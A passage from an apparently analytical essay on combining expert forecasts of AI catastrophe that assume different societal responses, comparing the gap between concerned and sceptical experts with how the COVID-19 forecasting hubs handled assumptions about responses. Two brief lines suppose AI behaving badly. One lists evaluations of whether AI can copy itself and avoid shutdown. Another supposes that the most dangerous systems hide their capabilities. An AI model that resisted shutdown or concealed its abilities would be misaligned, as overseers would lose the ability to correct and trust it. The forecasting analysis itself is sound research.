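Suppose both groups agreed that the risk is 20% if society does nothing more, and the sceptics' estimate was lower only because of the response they expect. Their discount would have to be 0.12/20, or 0.006, so the response would have to remove 99.4% of the risk on average. That figure is the product of r and e, so each would have to be at least 99.4%. With the groups' means, 23.8% and 0.46%, the requirement would still be 98%.

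The true requirement is probably higher, because the concerned group's 20% already includes some response. Six of its members lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them cited policy. One went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". That person moved from something like a business-as-usual estimate towards an all-in one, with an implied discount of 0.86. If the whole group's 20% already assumed that the response would halve the risk, the shared baseline would be 40%, and the sceptics would have to assume that the response removes 99.7% of it.

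None of the studies suggests that a response would be that effective. The largest reduction in the Delphi table is 58% of the risk. If the sceptics were certain of a response that achieved this, 20% would fall to 8.4%, still 70 times their median. The comparison is loose because the Delphi event is much milder than extinction. But the sceptics themselves did not claim that responses would be near-perfect, and one complained that AI experts "understate the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails". Guardrails that removed 90% of the risk would leave 2%, about 17 times the sceptics' median.

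Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants how likely various events were by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if each event happened. They used the participants' other answers to calculate the risk if each event did not happen. The table gives medians for five possible societal responses.

| Response by 2030 | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: risk with / without it | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: risk with / without it |
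|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | 36% | 18% / 27.8% | 50% | 0.10% / 0.14% |
| International pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| Intergovernmental AI safety body | 25% | 17% / 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% / 0.12% |
| US law requiring tests before release | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

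The sceptics thought regulation more likely than the concerned group did, but they thought a safety body, a pause and compulsory testing less likely. If the concerned group had given regulation the sceptics' 50% chance, its risk estimate would have fallen only from about 24% to 23%. Even with a widely accepted solution to alignment, the concerned group would put the risk at 2%, 20 times the sceptics' estimate.

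These numbers understate how much the response matters, however. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants estimated the risk as if they had learned that each event had happened, not as if someone had imposed it, so the risk after regulation includes whatever bad news led governments to regulate. The sceptics might also have given a risk much higher than 0.14% if asked to assume that governments couldn't regulate AI, however dangerous it became. They expected society to respond well to early signs of harm, and a question about regulation by 2030 can't measure the effect of a response they expected only if such signs appeared.

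Their other answers are better evidence that the gap has more than one source. When the event was the death of over 60% of humanity within five years, instead of an existential catastrophe, the median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. The ratio between the groups fell from about 170 to 32, which fits the sceptics' argument that killing everyone is very hard. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

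Slower change gives people more time to respond, so timing and response can't be separated completely. But both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, and they still disagreed about what would follow. Different assumptions about society's response could plausibly explain a factor of two between their risk estimates, or perhaps ten for someone very confident in society. The remaining factor of 17 or more would have to come from beliefs about AI's goals, its ability to kill and the speed of change.

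Events before 2030 will not settle much of the disagreement either. Rosenberg and colleagues searched for questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

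### Why a warning can raise or lower the estimate

In the panel's ninth wave, forecasters disagreed about whether an AI disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some thought smaller warning events would lead to protective rules first, lowering the chance of the worst outcome. But a warning event is also evidence that AI is dangerous, so it could raise or lower estimates of the risk.

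The adversarial collaboration asked about "escalating warning shots", two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if this happened, because the deaths would show that AI is more dangerous, and society worse at controlling it, than they had thought. They gave the events a 0.25% chance.

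In the concerned group, whether the warnings raised or lowered the estimated risk depended on how long people were meant to spend on the question. In a version meant to take about ten minutes, the median risk was 37% with the warnings and 23% without them. In a version meant to take about an hour, it was 17% with them and again 23% without. One possible reason is that people think of the danger immediately but need longer to work out how governments would react. With only 11 people in the group, chance or small differences in wording could also explain the reversal.

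*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), another study from the same institute, found the opposite of the hour-long answer. Experts built branching diagrams of forecasting questions, in which each answer changes the probability of what comes later. They considered extinction more than twice as likely if a warning event happened as if it did not. The warning event involved AI taking over administrative power from people, not deaths. An event like that may alarm the public less and may be harder to reverse. Only four to six experts answered each question, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

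Separating the two effects of a warning explains both results. In the earlier example, dangerous and mild futures are equally likely, and a response lowers the risk from 55% to 6% in dangerous futures and from 5% to 2% in mild ones. If warnings occur in 40% of the dangerous futures and 10% of the mild ones, four out of five warnings come from dangerous futures.

If nobody ever responds, a warning matters only as evidence of danger, raising the estimated risk from 30% to 45%, while the lack of one lowers it to 25%. If society instead has a 30% chance of responding when there is no warning, the risk without a warning falls to about 19%. The effect of a warning on the estimate then depends on how much it raises the chance of a response.

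| Chance of a response after a warning | Risk after a warning |
|---|---|
| 30%, the same as without one | 33% |
| 66% | 19% |
| 90% | 9% |

In this example, a warning lowers the estimate only if it more than doubles the chance of a response. With a smaller increase, the bad news raises the estimate by more than the added chance of a response lowers it.

The balance also depends on what people believed beforehand. Someone already sure that AI is dangerous learns little from a warning, so its main effect is to make a response more likely, whereas someone who thought AI was almost certainly safe learns a lot. That would explain why the same deaths raised the sceptics' estimate 13-fold and lowered the concerned group's in the longer exercise.

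A modeller who lowers a risk estimate because society may react to warnings should therefore also include the bad news that raises it from 30% to 45%. If the modeller only multiplied the 30% baseline by a discount for the response, a 90% chance of a response would give a risk of about 7%, compared with 9% in the table.

The example also assumes that dangerous systems give more warnings than mild ones. If the most dangerous systems are good at hiding what they can do, the pattern could reverse, and a response would be less likely in the dangerous futures than in the mild ones. With warnings in 10% of the dangerous futures and 40% of the mild ones, the risk without a response would be 15% after a warning and 35% when there was no warning.

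## How COVID-19 forecasters combined projections with different response assumptions

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in 2020, when they combined COVID-19 projections that assumed different societal responses. The number of deaths depended partly on lockdowns, masks and people's own caution, and forecasters made different assumptions about all of these. Within weeks, they could compare their projections with what happened, which nobody can yet do with estimates of AI catastrophe.

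### Pooling without a shared assumption

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Each week, teams submitted forecasts for the next few weeks, and the hub combined them into one "ensemble" forecast. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

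The organisers of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for "unconditional" forecasts, which would average over every way the epidemic might change (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*). In practice, most models assumed a particular course for policy and behaviour.

Unlike most compilers of p(doom) lists, the CDC published forecasters' assumptions about how society would respond. The CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) page for mid-December groups the 37 teams in the deaths ensemble by these assumptions. Six made assumptions about how social distancing would change, and 31 assumed that existing measures would continue for the next four weeks. A month later, the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) page for new cases listed four teams that made assumptions about changes in social distancing, 28 that assumed existing measures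 would continue, and one that combined both approaches.

Business-as-usual forecasts made up 84% of the deaths ensemble. An arithmetic mean would therefore include only about 16% of the average change the other six groups expected. From late July 2020, the hub used the median instead, which might include even less.

The ensemble still did well when Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models on their forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. They used an error measure that penalises both wide ranges and outcomes outside them. The ensemble's error was 39% lower than that of a baseline model that repeated the latest week's deaths, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Its 95% ranges contained the true number 90% of the time.

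The mixture most likely did so little harm because the forecasts had a short horizon. People who die of COVID-19 usually caught it weeks earlier, so a restriction that starts today can hardly change the number of deaths this month. In the formula, re was close to zero, so a business-as-usual forecast and an all-in forecast were almost the same.

The scores of individual models fit this explanation. The two best had errors 37% and 36% below the baseline, and both were on the CDC's December list of models that assumed no change. Five of the six groups that did model a change were also evaluated, and their errors ranged from 8% below the baseline to 51% above it. This is weak evidence, because the models differed in many other ways. Three of those five were badly overconfident, with 95% ranges that contained the true number only about a third of the time.

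Across all teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams consistently forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Much of that increase arose because their models did not allow for rising deaths. Even within four weeks, models tended to forecast too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the true number of deaths less than 80% of the time.

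### Agreeing on scenarios first

Forecasters looking six months ahead can't ignore how society will respond. In December 2020, a group of modellers formed the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub to make longer projections. They specified a set of assumptions before any team ran its model, then asked what would happen if those assumptions were true. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, count 14 public rounds between February 2021 and November 2022, each with four to nine teams, and projections reaching 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

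Nearly every round used a two-by-two grid of scenarios. In spring 2021, for example, *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, 2021) combined high and low vaccination with two rates at which people and governments might abandon masks and distancing. Six teams projected all four combinations, and the hub pooled the results for each combination separately. Depending on the scenario, weekly deaths would peak in May at between 7,000 and 11,100. Borchering and colleagues warned that these were not forecasts of the most likely outcome. In April, reported disease was already at the low end of the projections.

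The hub still works this way. *EpiNarrate* (2026) describes the hub's round for the 2025–26 season, which has five scenarios. The baseline scenario has no booster vaccination. The other four differ in who is eligible for a booster and when the campaign starts.

### The Delta round

The hub's seventh round, in the summer of 2021, shows how the method worked and where it failed. *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* (Truelove, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes each step.

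The organisers designed the grid in late June, as the Delta variant was becoming dominant. In its scenarios, vaccination levelled off at 70% or 80% of eligible people, and Delta was 40% or 60% more transmissible than the earlier Alpha variant. The organisers took the two vaccination levels from surveys of vaccine hesitancy.

Nine teams then fitted their models to data up to 3 July and ran all four scenarios to the end of the year. For each week, state and scenario, they submitted probability distributions for cases, hospitalisations and deaths.

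For each scenario, the hub averaged the teams' probabilities after dropping the highest and lowest at every point. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* explains that averaging probabilities this way preserves the variation between models, whereas averaging quantiles treats it as sampling error and cancels it. Preserving the variation makes more sense once every team has the same scenario, because the remaining differences are more likely to be real disagreements about the epidemic.

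The hub published the results in early July, two months before the wave peaked. The table compares the two scenarios closest to the real Delta variant with the weekly peaks that later occurred.

| Weekly peak | Projected with 80% vaccinated | Projected with 70% vaccinated | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 349,000 | 414,000 | 1.15 million |
| Hospitalisations | 46,000 | 56,000 | 87,000 |
| Deaths | 4,700 | 6,000 | 14,000 |

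The ensemble got the timing about right and ranked the states well by how hard Delta would hit them in July, but it projected only 30–36% of the cases at the peak. Its 95% ranges included the real peak but were very wide. With 70% vaccinated, the range for weekly cases was 140,000 to 1.5 million. For the first nine weeks, reported cases were above the top of the range.

The shortfall came mainly from assumptions that the grid left to each team. Howerton and colleagues found that most later estimates of Delta's transmissibility fell within the assumed range, and that more people got vaccinated than in either scenario, which should have made the wave smaller. But eight of the nine teams wrongly assumed that immunity would not fade, and each team made its own assumptions about masks and distancing. Howerton and colleagues suspect that people had relaxed their precautions because cases were low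 in early summer, which would mean that their behaviour was a reaction to the apparent danger.

Keeping the scenarios separate let officials see the estimated effect of higher vaccination, which a single forecast would not have shown. In the ensemble projection, raising vaccination from 70% to 80% would prevent about 21,000 deaths by January, or 22% of the total. That 22% corresponds to the effectiveness in the running example. Combining the scenarios into one forecast would still have required a probability for each.

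### Scoring projections when no scenario came true

A projection can miss because its scenario didn't happen or because the model was wrong. Howerton and colleagues tried to separate these two causes.

Howerton and colleagues first checked the scenarios' assumptions. The 14 rounds had 28 assumptions that varied between scenarios, such as the level of vaccination, and the researchers could check 19 of them against later data. The true value fell between the two assumed values for 14 of the 19. They could not check any of the assumptions about masks and distancing, because they found no good data on how well people complied or how much the measures helped.

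They then chose which projections to score. They discarded every week after an unexpected variant began causing more than half of infections, because none of that round's scenarios matched reality any longer. Such a variant took over in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. Omicron forced the hub to cancel one round before publication. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenario closest to what had happened. For example, if a round had assumed 70% and 80% vaccination and the true figure was 77%, they would score the 80% scenario. When they couldn't choose between two scenarios, they gave each half the weight. They kept 31% of the original projections, counting each week of each scenario separately.

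On those weeks, the ensemble was much better than a typical single model, though still overconfident.

| Outcome | Ensemble's 95% ranges that held the true number | Median for single models | Ensemble's error against a no-change baseline | Ensemble's error against the Forecast Hub, four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 46% lower | 48% higher |
| Hospitalisations | 80% | 42% | 39% lower | 41% higher |
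| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 58% lower | About twice as high |

The comparison in the last column puts the Scenario Hub at a disadvantage, because the Forecast Hub's teams made new forecasts every week from fresh data. But the Scenario Hub also had an advantage, because its teams made projections for several scenarios each time, and Howerton and colleagues chose which scenario to score after seeing what had happened.

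They also checked whether the chosen scenarios gave the best projections, as they should if the models were sound. This was true for only 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the other 18, the ensemble was sometimes accurate because errors in the scenario and in the models cancelled out. When cases, hospitalisations or deaths were rising, the ensemble's median projection showed a rise only 24% of the time.

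The evaluation does not test the estimate that higher vaccination would prevent 21,000 deaths, because nobody observed the same Delta wave in the United States in autumn 2021 with fewer people vaccinated. Howerton and colleagues say that decisions about an intervention depend on such contrasts between scenarios, and that they did not assess them. The accuracy scores use weekly data from 50 states, but they are for projections under roughly the conditions that occurred, and the estimated effect of the response still comes only from models.

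### What shared assumptions did and did not fix

An earlier exercise provides the clearest evidence that teams can read the same instruction differently. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) gave 16 modelling groups the same imaginary American county of 100,000 people and four policies for reopening workplaces in May 2020. They asked the groups to project, among other things, how many days non-essential workplaces would be closed.

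Under the strictest policy, workplaces stayed closed from 15 May to 15 November, so every group should have estimated 184 days of closure. In the first round, the answers varied widely. For example, some groups counted from the first stay-at-home order, and one adjusted for essential businesses and imperfect compliance. The organisers then held a discussion to settle what the terms meant, and in the second round every group gave the same number.

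After the discussion, the models' projections of infections still differed greatly, although nearly all the models ranked the policies in a similar order, with full closure best for health and immediate reopening worst. A clarifying discussion should have this result, because averaging can then combine different views about the epidemic without mixing in different readings of the question. The pooled projection for full closure had a median of 73 deaths. In 84 real counties that had roughly followed that policy, the median was 48, well within the projected range.

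The Scenario Hub's specifications allowed similar differences. In the spring 2021 round's scenarios, adherence to masking and distancing fell by 50% or 80% from its March level, but each team made its own estimate of that level. Two teams could therefore apply the same percentage and still assume different amounts of distancing. Similarly, two people can agree to assume that AI safety work stays at "today's level" but disagree about what that level is.

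A later round specified how long immunity lasts on average and the minimum to which it falls. The teams still had to decide how immunity declines to that minimum, and small differences in that curve greatly changed some projections. The models' projections differed substantially and performed poorly, although the specified values agreed with later research.

None of these studies directly tests whether fixing assumptions makes a pooled forecast more accurate. A direct test would require the same teams to answer the same question with and without shared scenarios. Comparing the two hubs can't settle the question because their forecast horizons were so different. The imaginary-county exercise comes closest, but it shows only that discussion can remove one kind of misunderstanding.

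### Using the method for AI

The organisers of an AI survey could describe the response before anyone answers and ask every expert to estimate the risk with and without it. The panel that gave a meaningless average of 22.5% would then give 30% without the response and 5% with it. The 2026 Delphi study asked for a similar pair of estimates but left the mitigations undefined. A discussion like the one Shea and colleagues held, covering what the scenario means but not how large the risk is, would be an easy way to find differences in interpretation.

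A grid would also help when society is more likely to respond if AI is dangerous. Experts could give a risk and a probability for each of the four cases in the earlier table, which covers dangerous and mild futures with and without a response. The organisers could then calculate the all-in estimate without assuming that the response is independent of the danger.

The accuracy scores don't carry over to AI. The COVID-19 hubs could compare thousands of projections with weekly results, but an existential catastrophe can happen only once, and if it killed everyone, nobody could score the forecasts. If no catastrophe occurs by 2050, that would be only weak evidence for a 2% forecast over a 15% forecast, because the first gives that outcome only about 1.15 times the probability that the second does (0.98/0.85).

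Some responses to AI will also be harder to measure than vaccinations. Officials can check whether a law requiring AI models to be tested before release has passed, much as they can count vaccine doses. But voluntary restraint by companies is more like mask-wearing, which Howerton and colleagues could not evaluate even afterwards.

Long time horizons are another obstacle. New variants made half of the Scenario Hub's public rounds outdated within months, and many AI estimates run to 2050 or 2100. The hub responded by writing new scenarios, completing 16 rounds in under two years. An AI panel could do the same, provided it published the full scenario with each set of estimates, so that readers could tell whether an estimate changed because forecasters had revised their views or because the scenario was different.
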